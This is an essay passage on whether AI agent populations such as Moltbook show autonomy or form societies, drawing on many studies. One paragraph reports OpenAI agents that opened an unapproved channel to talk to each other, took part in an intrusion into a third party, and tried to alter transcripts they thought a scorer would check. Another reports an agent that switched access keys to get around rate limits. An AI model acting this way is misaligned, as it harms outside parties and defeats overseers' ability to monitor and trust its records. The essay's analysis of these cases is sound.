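One objection compares an agent's stored goals to a novelist's notes. A note that the heroine wants to marry off her friend guides what she does in the next chapter, yet there is no heroine to want anything. Defenders can reply that the heroine's wishes affect only the book, whereas an agent's stored goal can cause a real email to be sent. But this reply makes their case depend on effects in the outside world, and Smallville's effects stayed inside the program. Another objection is that stored sentences often fail to guide an agent when they should, as when Tom planned to meet Isabella at a party that he wasn't sure existed. People forget things as well, so this seems to weaken the case without defeating it. Some philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, also treat conscious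 experience as part of belief. If they are right, the argument can't be settled until we know whether the agents are conscious.

None of these objections addresses the most important problem for autonomy, which is that even if Isabella wants to hold a party, the researchers gave her that desire. The argument makes the desire hers in the sense that it is stored in her memory and influences what she does, but this is also true of a desire that somebody planted.

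### Did posts reflect the agents' circumstances?

Alexander's tests require agents that have tasks outside the forum, as Moltbook's agents usually did. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes them as personal assistants and coding agents that post alongside their main jobs, much as programmers answer questions online.

Alexander checked a few posts against outside records for his earlier tour of the site, *Best Of Moltbook* (2026). The oddest case was an agent called Emma. Other agents were suspicious of its story about "last year" because its software was so new, so Emma pointed them to a Reddit comment by its owner. Alexander found the comment, which was eight months old and named an assistant called Emma. The story therefore had a basis in fact, but he couldn't tell how the agent knew it, and the owner may have suggested the post.

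Other posts failed the test of having real causes. One agent thanked another for a workflow that had ended its weeks of debate about software design. Alexander nearly took this as a good example of Moltbook becoming real, until he reflected that no AI could spend weeks thinking about such a thing and that these agents had existed for only a few weeks. Agents continued to make claims like this. The top posts that the *Moltbook Weekly Report* (2026) lists for March 9 to 15 include two by an agent called Hazel_OC. One complains that agents cite 30-day experiments that took eight seconds of computing. The other reports that Hazel_OC followed its system prompt perfectly for 30 days and saw its owner's satisfaction drop 18 percent.

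Asking the agents doesn't help much. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), six owners passed questions to their agents, and one agent answered that running a real task gave it concrete failures to write about. This may be true, but an agent that invents experiments could have invented this answer too.

The best evidence comes from *Autoreflection*, in which the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) examined 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days and picked out three agents that posted too fast for anyone to be typing. The agents wrote accurately about their memory files and about what they lost when they summarised their own history. Lewis points out that they can't have learned about Moltbook in training, because the major developers released no newly trained models between its launch and February 5. Their posts about the site had to come from what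 they were reading at the time.

The argument is good, but its conclusion is modest, because an agent can easily tell that it has a memory file when the file is in its prompt. One of the three, Ronin, comes closer to the crypto example. It complained that limits on how often it could call its model had left it unable to function, and it reported building a system that switches access keys when it hits a limit. If that is true, an obstacle led to a complaint and then to a change in how the agent worked. But Lewis's evidence for both the obstacle and the fix comes from Ronin's own posts.

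### Did anything leave the forum?

Alexander wrote that even a small strike by AI agents would move him towards calling Moltbook real. An agent called ClaudeAlliance had proposed a strike on March 1, in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours so that companies selling access to models would lose business. Two other agents, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd, offered to join.

There seems to be no record that the strike took place. *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, an essay about Meta's purchase of the site, says that agents "staged a labor strike", but its only detail is that a faction published manifestos demanding the switch. The essay also says that agent religions banned outside calls on the Sabbath, which looks suspiciously like the rule Alexander made up for his example. We can't rule out a tiny strike, since three agents changing models for a day would leave little trace,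 but a large one would probably have left better evidence.

Alexander saw agents notice the spammers and make vague attempts to deal with them. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* reports that a bot called Clawd Clawderberg welcomed Moltbook users, removed spam and banned offenders. But the bot belonged to Schlicht, Moltbook's operator, so the agents had not come up with this moderation themselves.

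Agents also traded a lot of advice about memory. Neither Alexander nor Lewis documents a memory tool that agents proposed on the forum, built, and persuaded others to use. Alexander did find some new websites for agents, but he thought they had all had human help. An agent called void_watcher produced a first version of Moltspeak, a language with different words for "I" depending on whether the agent means the current session or a self pieced together from notes. Other agents suggested improvements, and void_watcher accepted one as worth developing in version 0.2. The account stopped posting on February 2, and version 0.2 never appeared.

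The effects that have some support are small. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and Alexander thinks at least one of them did the job and got paid without human help. Ainun Najib, whose agent reminds his family to pray, tweeted that the agent had met another Indonesian's agent on the site and made the introduction. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* quotes an agent that read a post about working while one's owner sleeps and replied that its own owner had just approved a nightly routine, though the only evidence of the approval is the agent's reply.

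Effects within the forum are easier to show. Najib's agent, AI-Noon, introduced the idea of *isnad*, the Islamic practice of checking each person in the chain that handed down a saying of the Prophet. A much busier agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to checking who had vetted software add-ons. Lewis counted 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts that use the word, of which 1,431 name eudaemon_0 and 34 name AI-Noon. Ideas clearly spread, which is more than Alexander saw in the first weekend. These counts don't show that any agent turned down an add-on as a result. We also don't know how eudaemon_0 retained the terms it took from AI-Noon. Lewis infers that it wrote them into its memory files. Alexander, writing about a different term, *ikhlas* (sincerity), guessed that a messaging app built by eudaemon_0's owner kept it in the agent's prompt.

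Kantrowitz (2026), in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, thought that the forum had been mostly role-play but worried about what would happen when it wasn't, since the same agents can shop, send email and build software. Agents elsewhere soon had much larger effects. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, describes two incidents in which OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate although they had no approved one. In one, several hundred agents that were supposed to be isolated took part in a days-long intrusion into a third party. The investigators warn that their analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated, but the intrusion was a real effect however well they did so.

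### The four-hour limit

Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet." The agents were good at founding things but bad at continuing them, which he attributed to their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, it was about four hours. In four hours a person can invent a religion and write its manifesto but can't build a church. Time horizons were doubling every five months, so Alexander thought Moltbook might gradually turn from fake to real.

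The limit has since risen a lot. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Alexander's rate of doubling would have raised the limit from four hours to about 15, although the change of tasks makes that hard to compare with METR's figure. We can no longer safely assume that a project is beyond an agent because it would take a person more than an afternoon. This applies most to projects like a memory tool, because METR's tasks are largely software with checkable answers, and an agent can test whether a memory tool works.

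Time horizons matter less for strikes and religions, because they measure how much work a task contains, not how many days an agent can keep pursuing it. Agreeing in early February to change models on March 1 takes a few minutes and a reminder, which OpenClaw can schedule. If the strike never happened, the more likely reason is that the agreement didn't stay in the agents' prompts, or that they had no reason to honour it.

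Making a model more capable doesn't supply that reason. METR's tasks come with a goal, whereas an agent told to write something interesting has finished once it posts the manifesto. Alexander found only four people or agents willing to discuss their prompts, and most of the prompts were variations on "go viral" or "be crazy". The forum's later history fits this explanation. By September, posts mentioning Crustafarianism had almost vanished from Exame's sample, even though models had improved greatly. The mix of accounts had also changed, which may explain some of the decline, but better models evidently weren't enough to keep the religion going.

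### Puppets that pass the tests

A real effect shows that an act matters, but not whose act it is. If a puppet knocks over a candle and the theatre burns down, the fire is real, and the puppeteer started it. A similar case occurred on Moltbook, where an agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and collected 316,416 upvotes, apparently through a flaw in the voting system. A cryptocurrency in its name reached a nominal value of $4.35 million. Few posts on the site had more effect, but Alexander was sure that a human had orchestrated the whole campaign, and he thought it showed nothing about AI behaviour.

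The causes test rules out some of these cases. Shellraiser's announcement seems to have reflected someone's wish to promote a coin, not the agent's own circumstances, so it would fail. An agent that complains about crypto work because its owner ordered a complaint would also fail, since it would have complained even if the project were going smoothly.

As Alexander states it, though, the test combines two questions: whether a statement is accurate and whether it comes from a state that guides the agent. In the intrusion that Simon describes, the agents told one another that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts, and some tried to alter the records. The scorer existed, but it did not inspect the transcripts. The agents' claim was false, yet it explains what they did, just as fear explains why someone runs from a harmless noise. Emma's story, by contrast, was accurate but may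 have come straight from the owner. It would be better to ask whether a post comes from a state that responds to the agent's circumstances and guides what it does elsewhere.

Even this version has a gap, because an owner can install the state as well as the words. Suppose the persona file says that the agent hates crypto, and the agent complains, then picks drop shipping the next day. We might catch this by noticing that it complains just as much when the project has no bugs. But if the owner adds a line saying that buggy projects make the agent irritable, its complaints will rise and fall with the bugs and predict its later choices, so the agent will pass every test.

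I think that is the right result, as far as it goes.

A man who got his temper from his father is still really angry when he shouts. An agent can likewise be really annoyed, in the same functional sense, even if its owner wrote its temper. So role-play can be real action, and "it's only role-play" is a poor objection to the claim that an agent has operational autonomy. Whether the agent governs itself is still open, because its owner decided what would annoy it.

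Alexander seems to notice the difficulty, because his verdict relies on more than his own tests. He regards agents as carrying out orders if their owners told them to "start a religion" or "organize an agent strike". He also discounts the religions that lasted, partly because a prompt may have told their founders to keep working at them. But a religion that lasts because of its founder's prompt could prevent just as many tool calls on the Sabbath as any other religion. To discount it, he needs a condition about where the goal came from, which neither of his tests includes.

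## The view that a society needs its own goals, rules and lasting ties

Alexander's tests examine one agent at a time, so a forum full of agents that passed them could still fail to be a society. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, propose four properties that would make an agent population a society: individualized objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale and complexity. They think no existing population has all four.

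### The four properties

Agents have individualized objectives when each pursues its own interests, or those of its user, independently of any goal of the whole system. These objectives can be the same. Traders who all try to make money qualify, because each would keep doing so even if it hurt the others or the market. A software team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer doesn't qualify, because its agents have different jobs but no purpose apart from the program they are writing.

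Rules and governance are constraints that the platform or the society places on its members. They determine what agents may do, what they can see, how disputes are resolved and what happens to an agent that breaks a rule. Lee and colleagues contrast such a society with agents on the open internet that each gather information, post or negotiate for their own user. These agents may interact often, but they share no protocol or norms and have nowhere to take a dispute.

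Autonomy means that agents can reason and act independently. A user may give an agent a high-level goal, but the agent must remain the "primary locus of decision-making". Trading algorithms on a stock exchange interact in huge numbers, under strict rules, each for its own firm's profit, but they aren't autonomous because they carry out strategies that people programmed in advance.

Scale and complexity require a large population whose members keep interacting, so that patterns form that nobody could explain by looking at the members individually. Two or three agents negotiating a price can have all the other properties, but they are too few to form communities or waves of opinion. Commercial chatbots serve billions of people, but the chatbots have no lasting influence on one another.

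Lee and colleagues argue that Smallville was too small and that its agents shared cooperative goals. Economic simulations give agents competing profit goals but often involve only two of them. Moltbook is large enough, but its public posts aren't enough to determine how far the agents make their own decisions or whether they have stable objectives. The claim that Smallville's agents shared goals is debatable, since Isabella wanted to hold a party and another agent wanted to be mayor. But the test is whether agents would pursue their objectives against opposition, and there is little reason to think so from Isabella's behavior, since she rarely turned down a suggestion.

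### Rules that make a society possible

Lee and colleagues think that rules help to make a population a society, as well as limiting what its agents would otherwise do. People who argue about Moltbook usually treat rules as limits. The rules of chess create the game rather than restrict an earlier activity, since nobody could checkmate anyone without them. Similarly, when a platform fixes how agents interact or penalises manipulation, it gives agents with separate goals a common structure to pursue them in.

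If this is right, the rules Moltbook's operators wrote for its agents don't in themselves count against calling the agents a society, but it matters what the rules do. A limit of three posts a day leaves an agent free to decide what to post and whether to post at all. When operators instruct an agent to fetch the feed, read it and comment, they make part of that decision themselves. Moltbook's files contained both kinds of text, but only the limits resemble a constitution, while the instructions are closer to a task list.

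Lee and colleagues appeal to social contract theory, in which people accept shared constraints as the terms of living together. Moltbook's agents never accepted their constraints, which the operators could rewrite at any time. The framework's definition of society doesn't depend on who writes the rules. That is reasonable, because people living under a dictator still form a society even though they don't govern themselves.

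### Societies of operators

Lee and colleagues regard agents that carry out fixed strategies as a society of their operators. In the stock exchange example, the members of the society are the trading firms. One objection is that algorithms sometimes do things together that no firm wanted, such as causing a sudden crash in prices. Lee and colleagues call such patterns "strictly downstream consequences of human design choices". People did design every part, but that doesn't mean anyone chose the result. The claim is more convincing if it is about decisions, since the algorithms only applied rules that their firms had already chosen.

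Much of Moltbook fits this description. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten public datasets from the forum's first month, covering 148,335 agents, about 1 million posts and 3.2 million comments. It found that 57 percent of the posts were orders in a fixed format for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. On February 9 alone, accounts posted 356,389 of these orders, 96 percent of the day's posts. A script can produce such posts without any model, and the operators presumably made the decision to trade.

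Some operators also seem to have run many accounts each. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found that 13.7 percent showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names, matching hours of activity or duplicate text. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same token order 2,411 times.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) use 40 days of data to reach the opposite conclusion. They rule out bot farms because only eight of the 106,916 X accounts they linked to Moltbook agents had more than one agent. But owners verify an agent by posting on X, so anyone who wanted many verified agents had a reason to open many X accounts. The median account had no followers, and 98.8 percent still had the default picture, as you would expect of throwaway accounts.

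None of this applies to an agent that reads a thread and composes an answer, because no fixed strategy determines what it will write. Moltbook was probably a society of operators in its token posts and something harder to classify in its conversations.

### When the owner's goal counts as the agent's

A population of 10,000 shopping agents, each told to buy its owner's groceries as cheaply as possible, would have all four properties if the agents used a marketplace with rules, haggled, traded tips about sellers and formed buying groups that nobody planned. Lee and colleagues accept a user's interests as an agent's objective, so the agents' instructions would qualify. But every goal would come from a customer, who could change it at any time.

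Like a shopping agent, a saleswoman told to sell more in Ohio pursues someone else's goal, but she has her own reasons for doing so and can quit. The framework doesn't require the agent to have its own reasons or be able to quit, so it describes operational autonomy with a lot of discretion.

That suits Lee and colleagues' purpose, which is to study behaviors such as collusion and herding, since agents can collude just as well over goals their owners gave them. But a population could meet Lee and colleagues' standard for a society without governing itself. To govern themselves, the agents would also need to be able to question or drop those goals and have some say in the rules.

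### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic's teams of mathematical agents show how much a population can do without individual objectives. In August 2026, a small team at the company set dozens of agents to formalize Andrew Wiles's 129-page 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Formalizing the proof meant writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic's report, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the rest, checked one another's statements, and finished in eleven days.

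*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. In *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reports how the agents organised themselves. One agent led and 999 helped. Anthropic supplied 60 statements to prove, along with definitions and 47 results from the earlier run, but let the lead divide the work. Within ten minutes the lead had set up five database tables for handing out tasks, sharing plans and notes, and recording subtasks and finished work.

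At first the lead put 16 or 17 agents on each statement. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The lead then postponed 47 that the helpers thought too hard and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten. Later, helpers began to create subtasks and take them without waiting for orders. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, at below 1 percent. The lead sent about 750 helpers to it, and they broke it into 2,418 subtasks and proved it. The whole run took 28.7 hours.

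This population was large and had plenty of operational autonomy. It also had rules that one of its own agents wrote, which Moltbook's agents never had. But it was like Lee and colleagues' software team, though much larger, because no helper had any stake in one lemma over another. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller case, in which Carlini set a team of 16 agents to write a 100,000-line compiler without active human intervention.

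Under this framework, such teams are not societies. Moltbook comes closer to being one, even though its agents coordinated far less well, because the framework doesn't measure capability. Employees of a firm also share a goal, but each of them wants to be paid and to go home, so the firm has to bargain with them. Nobody had to bargain with the 999 helpers, and if one had refused its assignment in order to pursue its own project, Anthropic would have treated that as a fault.

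### Do Moltbook's agents affect one another?

Moltbook's agents at least had different owners, and sometimes different aims, so researchers have looked for ties between them. Zhang and colleagues searched for keywords and counted 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy, along with 50 communities about religion. But writing about governance doesn't show that the agents governed themselves. Almost half the communities became inactive within an hour of their creation, and 88.8 percent of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. Only 4.1 percent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

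Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and divided their analysis into three layers. In the interaction layer, which covers what agents did with one another, 91.4 percent of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own thread, and 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes. A classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.6 percent of the comment pairs and post–comment pairs it examined.

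The content layer concerns whether profiles, communities and links mean anything, and they mostly didn't. Almost all agents (97.9 percent) never posted in a community that matched their profile. Only 12 of the 863 communities with enough posts to judge kept to a subject. The chess community discussed many subjects, but not chess. The instruction layer, discussed below, traces behaviour back to Moltbook's files and may explain some of this.

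Agents that barely converse may still change one another, just as people can learn a lot from a forum without replying to anyone. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for such change directly. They define AI socialization as adaptation in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. They turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects got similar lists, and looked for three kinds of change.

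They first split each active agent's posts into an earlier and a later half. The halves differed only modestly, and the agents didn't move towards the forum's average or in any other common direction. To see whether votes mattered, they took an agent's posts ten at a time and compared the next ten with the best-scoring and worst-scoring 30 percent:

net progress = increase in distance from the low-scoring posts − increase in distance from the high-scoring posts

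A positive result would mean that the agent was moving towards what the forum liked. The results centred on zero, and they looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes among the posts. For comments, they took the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post and the 20 it wrote afterwards:

influence = average similarity to that post afterwards − average similarity beforehand

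This also centred on zero, much as it did for randomly chosen posts the agent hadn't commented on. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that the way an agent changes comes from its model or initial prompt. They also found no lasting leaders. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, and when the researchers asked on the forum who mattered there, the agents didn't agree.

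The tests are well designed, but they would miss some kinds of influence. If an agent picked up one useful idea and mentioned it twice, its 20-post average would barely change. None of the three tests includes a human comparison, so we don't know how much an ordinary Reddit user would change.

Feng and colleagues believe that agents respond strongly to rewards. For each agent, they measured what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60 percent for the agents with the most karma, a running total of approval, and fell to about 35 percent near the middle of the ranking. This is weak evidence, because a share of 35 percent means that an agent posted less after its most upvoted post than before it. They also found that 71 percent of agents wrote posts less like their stated persona after that post. But agents were drifting from their personas over their first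 week anyway, so the votes may not have caused the change.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' evidence about norms is more interesting. When token orders flooded communities devoted to other subjects, agents wrote 886 posts about the orders, 305 of which were complaints. Some came from communities the orders hadn't reached. But the agents did little more than complain. They cast only 19,340 downvotes on all 1.3 million posts, although downvoting was their only way to push unwanted posts down.

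Feng and colleagues also found that hostility spread within threads. Hostile comments made up 13.7 percent of replies to hostile posts and 3.6 percent of replies to other posts. Some subjects may simply attract hostility, and *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that reply links show "conversational association, not causal intent". But a causal effect would be unsurprising, because the hostile post is in the prompt when the model writes its reply. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes an agent that disclosed sensitive details in 27 of 29 posts or comments after reading material that made disclosure seem normal. It concludes that exposure is enough to cause such disclosure, even if agents don't adopt a community's norms.

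This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found. Agents can affect one another strongly while the text is in the model's context and hardly at all a week later. Lasting ties also need something that brings an agent back to the same partner, such as a note in a memory file.

### Why the reciprocity figures differ

Reciprocity is the most quoted measure of ties on Moltbook, and the published figures range from 2.9 to 19.7 percent. The highest comes from Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, who studied 6,159 agents in the first three and a half days. Part of the gap is a matter of definition. Say that a link runs from one agent to another if the first has ever replied to the second. With L links in all and M pairs of agents linked both ways, there are two common measures:

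share of links returned = 2M / L

share of pairs that are mutual = M / (L − M)

Holtz measures reciprocity as a share of links. The 70,145 links connected 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs were mutual. These mutual pairs account for 19.7 percent of links but only 10.9 percent of pairs. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that 18,855 of 1,151,825 links are reciprocal, which would be 1.6 percent. Their reported figure of 3.3 percent is right if 18,855 is the number of mutual pairs, since each pair contains two links. The other two teams refer to pairs without giving a formula, so the table shows what their figures would become if they mean the share of pairs.

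| Study | Period | Published figure | Share of links returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 4.1% | 4.1%, or 7.9% if pairs |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 month | 2.9% | 2.9%, or 5.6% if pairs |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The choice of definition can roughly double or halve a figure, but it can't explain the difference between 20 percent and 3 percent. The forum's growth probably explains more. Holtz's data end on the morning of January 31, before most of the agents arrived. Many later agents stayed only briefly, and an agent that has left can't reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues also had trouble collecting long threads, so their data lack some replies to comments, where an author would normally answer a commenter.

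The number of others an agent replies to also limits its reciprocity. In Holtz's data, the median agent received replies from six others and replied to one, so it could return at most one of the six links. *Reciprocity in Social Networks with Capacity Constraints* (2014) examines this effect and reports reciprocity values from 0 to 90 percent across networks.

Comparisons with people therefore need care. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their reciprocity figure of 3.3 percent with 22 percent on Twitter, but the Twitter figure is for following, not replying. *Structure and Time-Evolution of an Internet Dating Community* shows how much reciprocity depends on the type of link. On one dating site, it was about 0.4 for messages, 1 for friendships and 0 for flirts, the last two by definition. Moltbook's ties look thin on any of these measures, but nobody has measured exactly how much thinner they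 are than those of a comparable human forum.

### What happened when the instructions changed

Some of the ties were missing because, until about March 1, the checklist that agents fetched from Moltbook didn't tell them to look for replies to their own posts. An agent that never opened its old threads couldn't answer anyone there or learn from the votes on its posts. But this doesn't help the case for self-governance, because OpenClaw agents were able to go back and look, and an agent that cared about a conversation would presumably have done so without a checklist.

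Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's files to study the effect of such instructions. They identified six changes and compared the forum before and after each. Their main conclusion is that hard limits changed behaviour overnight, but agents ignored soft guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

The changes in behaviour were large. On February 8 the site limited new agents to 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community on their first day, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. On February 14 a new line in the instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, and daily crypto posts there fell by 83 percent. Around March 1 a redesigned checklist for agents included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and posts across the site fell by 48 percent.

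The division into hard and soft doesn't hold up well, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues group the crypto ban and the advice against idle posting with the hard limits, but both were sentences that a model could have ignored. The redesigned checklist also made replying to activity on their own posts the agents' top priority, yet the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. It told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. These last figures cover just four days, but so far there is little sign that turning advice into a step makes agents follow it.

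Even the limit on new agents may not have had the effect it seems to have had. After it came in, new agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the supposed maximum of 3. They averaged only about 0.4 other actions, so few that the cap of 20 comments can't be the reason. The token orders peaked the day after the limit came in, so many of the new accounts were probably scripts that posted orders and never commented.

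Two findings still hold. Changes to a few files often coincided with large changes in how much agents posted, and some habits stayed the same throughout. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the stable habits, such as a flattering tone and near-identical self-descriptions, to the underlying models. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) calls Moltbook a "hybrid human–AI system" because of the human role in prompts and rules. All these datasets end by March 9, 2026, and later agents may well be better at keeping up a relationship, just as the helpers in Anthropic's second run were better at sharing work.

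### Ideas that spread without ties

Lewis accepts that the agents' interactions were flatter and fewer than people's but denies that this settles whether they influenced one another. Agents often take up each other's concepts without having a conversation. For example, the agent eudaemon_0 got the idea of *isnad* from AI-Noon and made it popular on the forum. It replied to AI-Noon only eight times and never commented on one of AI-Noon's posts, so a count of mutual links would barely show the connection.

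Agents also adapted the idea to their own circumstances. AI-Noon asked what would follow if most agents on the forum ran on the same model. eudaemon_0 replied that this would be like a chain of narrators who are all the same scholar, which gets longer without becoming more trustworthy. Another agent, Kindred_Stardust, applied *isnad* to its own memory files and asked how it could know that nobody had tampered with them. This is a practical security question as well as a philosophical one for an agent that rebuilds itself from text files at every session.

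Lewis calls the underlying capacity autoreflection. A system has it if it recognises that its environment acts on it, describes how it works, draws conclusions about its state from that description, and builds the results and other agents' responses back into itself. On February 4, for example, an agent called SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its protocol. Six minutes later, eudaemon_0 denied the merger and told readers to check who had written a post before trusting it.

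Not all of Lewis's examples show influence between agents. The Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, appears in 858 posts and comments, or about one in 2,500. It is so common in writing about identity that a model could easily mention it without having seen another agent do so. *Isnad* is better evidence because its arrival on the forum can be traced to a date and a source, although that source had Islamic teachings in its setup from the start.

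The dissent weakens the claim that Moltbook's agents had no influence on one another. It is weaker evidence that they formed a society, because Lee and colleagues require lasting interaction, and people can take ideas from Plutarch without having any tie to him. It also doesn't settle whether the agents had their own goals. Lewis notes that eudaemon_0's interest in trust closely matched its job of building a security tool for its owner. Lee and colleagues would accept that interest as the agent's own objective, but caring about trust may have been the owner's idea.

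## The view that autonomy requires physical grounding or self-maintenance

Some philosophers, biologists and roboticists think software agents lack a kind of goal that even a bacterium has, one that comes from needing to keep itself alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it would fall apart without it, and nobody gave it that goal. The agent eudaemon_0 may post about trust every day, but it loses nothing if every other agent ignores its advice.

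People agree less about what is missing, and they often treat three separate claims as one. The grounding claim is that an agent's symbols need a link to a reality outside them that can prove them wrong. The body claim is that the agent needs a physical body. The self-maintenance claim is that an autonomous system must keep producing and repairing itself, and would break down if it stopped. A system can meet one of these requirements without the others. A program that trades on live prices has a link to the outside world but no body, and a toy car has a body but can't repair it.

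### Words defined by other words

If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in Chinese, you could look up one word after another forever without finding out what any of them means. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, argues that the symbols in a computer have the same problem, because they mean "cat" or "mat" only to the people who interpret them. A robot could avoid this problem if it could pick out real cats and mats, handle them, and talk about them in a way that fits what it does with them.

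*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed the argument at programs that work on symbols by explicit rules. Language models learn from text instead, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes a dispute about whether text is enough for grounding. The more common view is that words alone cannot connect a system to the world. Others think that a model trained only on text can have internal states that correspond consistently to things outside it. Harnad's distinction between direct and indirect grounding, discussed in his *Language Writ Large* (2024), shows why this is hard to settle. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. A model trained only on text has seen neither, but it learns from sentences written by people who have.

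The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a stricter standard in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). His physical grounding hypothesis says that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. The system therefore needs sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that let a machine act). Typed input and output don't count. Brooks's reason was that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and complete, so a robot does better to keep checking it than to reason from a description.

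For example, his first robot, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, stronger for nearer objects, and moved in the direction of the sum of these forces. If nobody came near, it sat in the middle of the room. A second layer of control made it head in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it head for distant places. The obstacle-avoiding layer could push Allen off the third layer's course, so the third layer had to track where the robot had actually gone and correct for it.

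The physical grounding hypothesis has held up poorly as a claim about intelligence, since Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with only typed input and output. Brooks wasn't writing about self-governance, and his robot Allen illustrates why a body doesn't provide it. Allen had real sensors and wheels, but its designers had built in every urge it had.

### Code, money and mail

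*Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for agents. Ma and Narayanan have since developed this idea into a fuller argument. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on things in a reality outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They break intelligence into four abilities: motivation, prediction, understanding causes, and learning from experience.

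They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone, but that motivation, causal understanding and learning from experience do. To be motivated, an agent needs some states of its environment to count as better than others. To understand causes, it has to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs to know whether things went well. But all of this requires only an environment with consistent rules that responds to what the agent does. By trial and error, programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, in environments that consist entirely of rules.

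One objection is that digital environments carry far less information than the physical world. Ma and Narayanan consider this a practical limit rather than a limit in principle. They concede that a body may be the only workable way to develop an intuition for physical things, but they don't think intelligence requires one.

Their reply works well against the claim that autonomy requires a body, though everyday office software gives better examples than chess. Buggy code crashes however confident its author was. An email to a mistyped address bounces, and a payment either arrives or doesn't. Lean, the proof-checking language, would have rejected a false step in the Fermat proof whatever the agents thought of it. In each case, something outside the agent's text can show that the text is wrong.

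Forum posts usually have no such check. For example, nobody on Moltbook could have checked whether Hazel_OC had been perfectly obedient for 30 days. The same agent can therefore be well grounded while it repairs its owner's website and hardly grounded when it posts about the repair an hour later. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular activity is grounded than whether a whole population is. Live data, like the data Emergence World supplies to its agents, can ground some events in a simulated town while the rest remain fiction.

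But grounding doesn't make a goal the agent's own, and Ma and Narayanan don't suggest that it does. They allow that an "uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed" could be intelligent. Their main example is an agent that roams the internet, writes its own tools and keeps notes in files, much as an OpenClaw agent does. A cooperative person gives it a goal, such as earning a certain amount of money by a deadline, and the agent has to come up with all the ideas for reaching it. The example also assumes that computing and energy cost next to nothing. The agent therefore has neither a goal of its own nor a need to secure the resources it runs on, the two things that matter most to people who hold the self-maintenance claim.

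### Robots that agreed on words

The Talking Heads experiment, which the computer scientist Luc Steels and his colleagues began in 1999, is the best-known case of a population that built a shared vocabulary grounded in physical objects. The robots were pairs of cameras that could turn toward a whiteboard covered in coloured shapes. The agents were programs that travelled over the internet between sites in several cities, controlled a camera for a game, and left it to another agent.

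Each game had a speaker and a hearer:

1. The speaker chose one shape on the board and looked for a feature that set it apart from the others in view, such as being red or being on the left.
2. It produced a word that it associated with that feature, or made one up if it had none.
3. The hearer guessed which shape the speaker meant.
4. If the guess was wrong, the speaker indicated the right shape, and the hearer worked out what the word might have meant.
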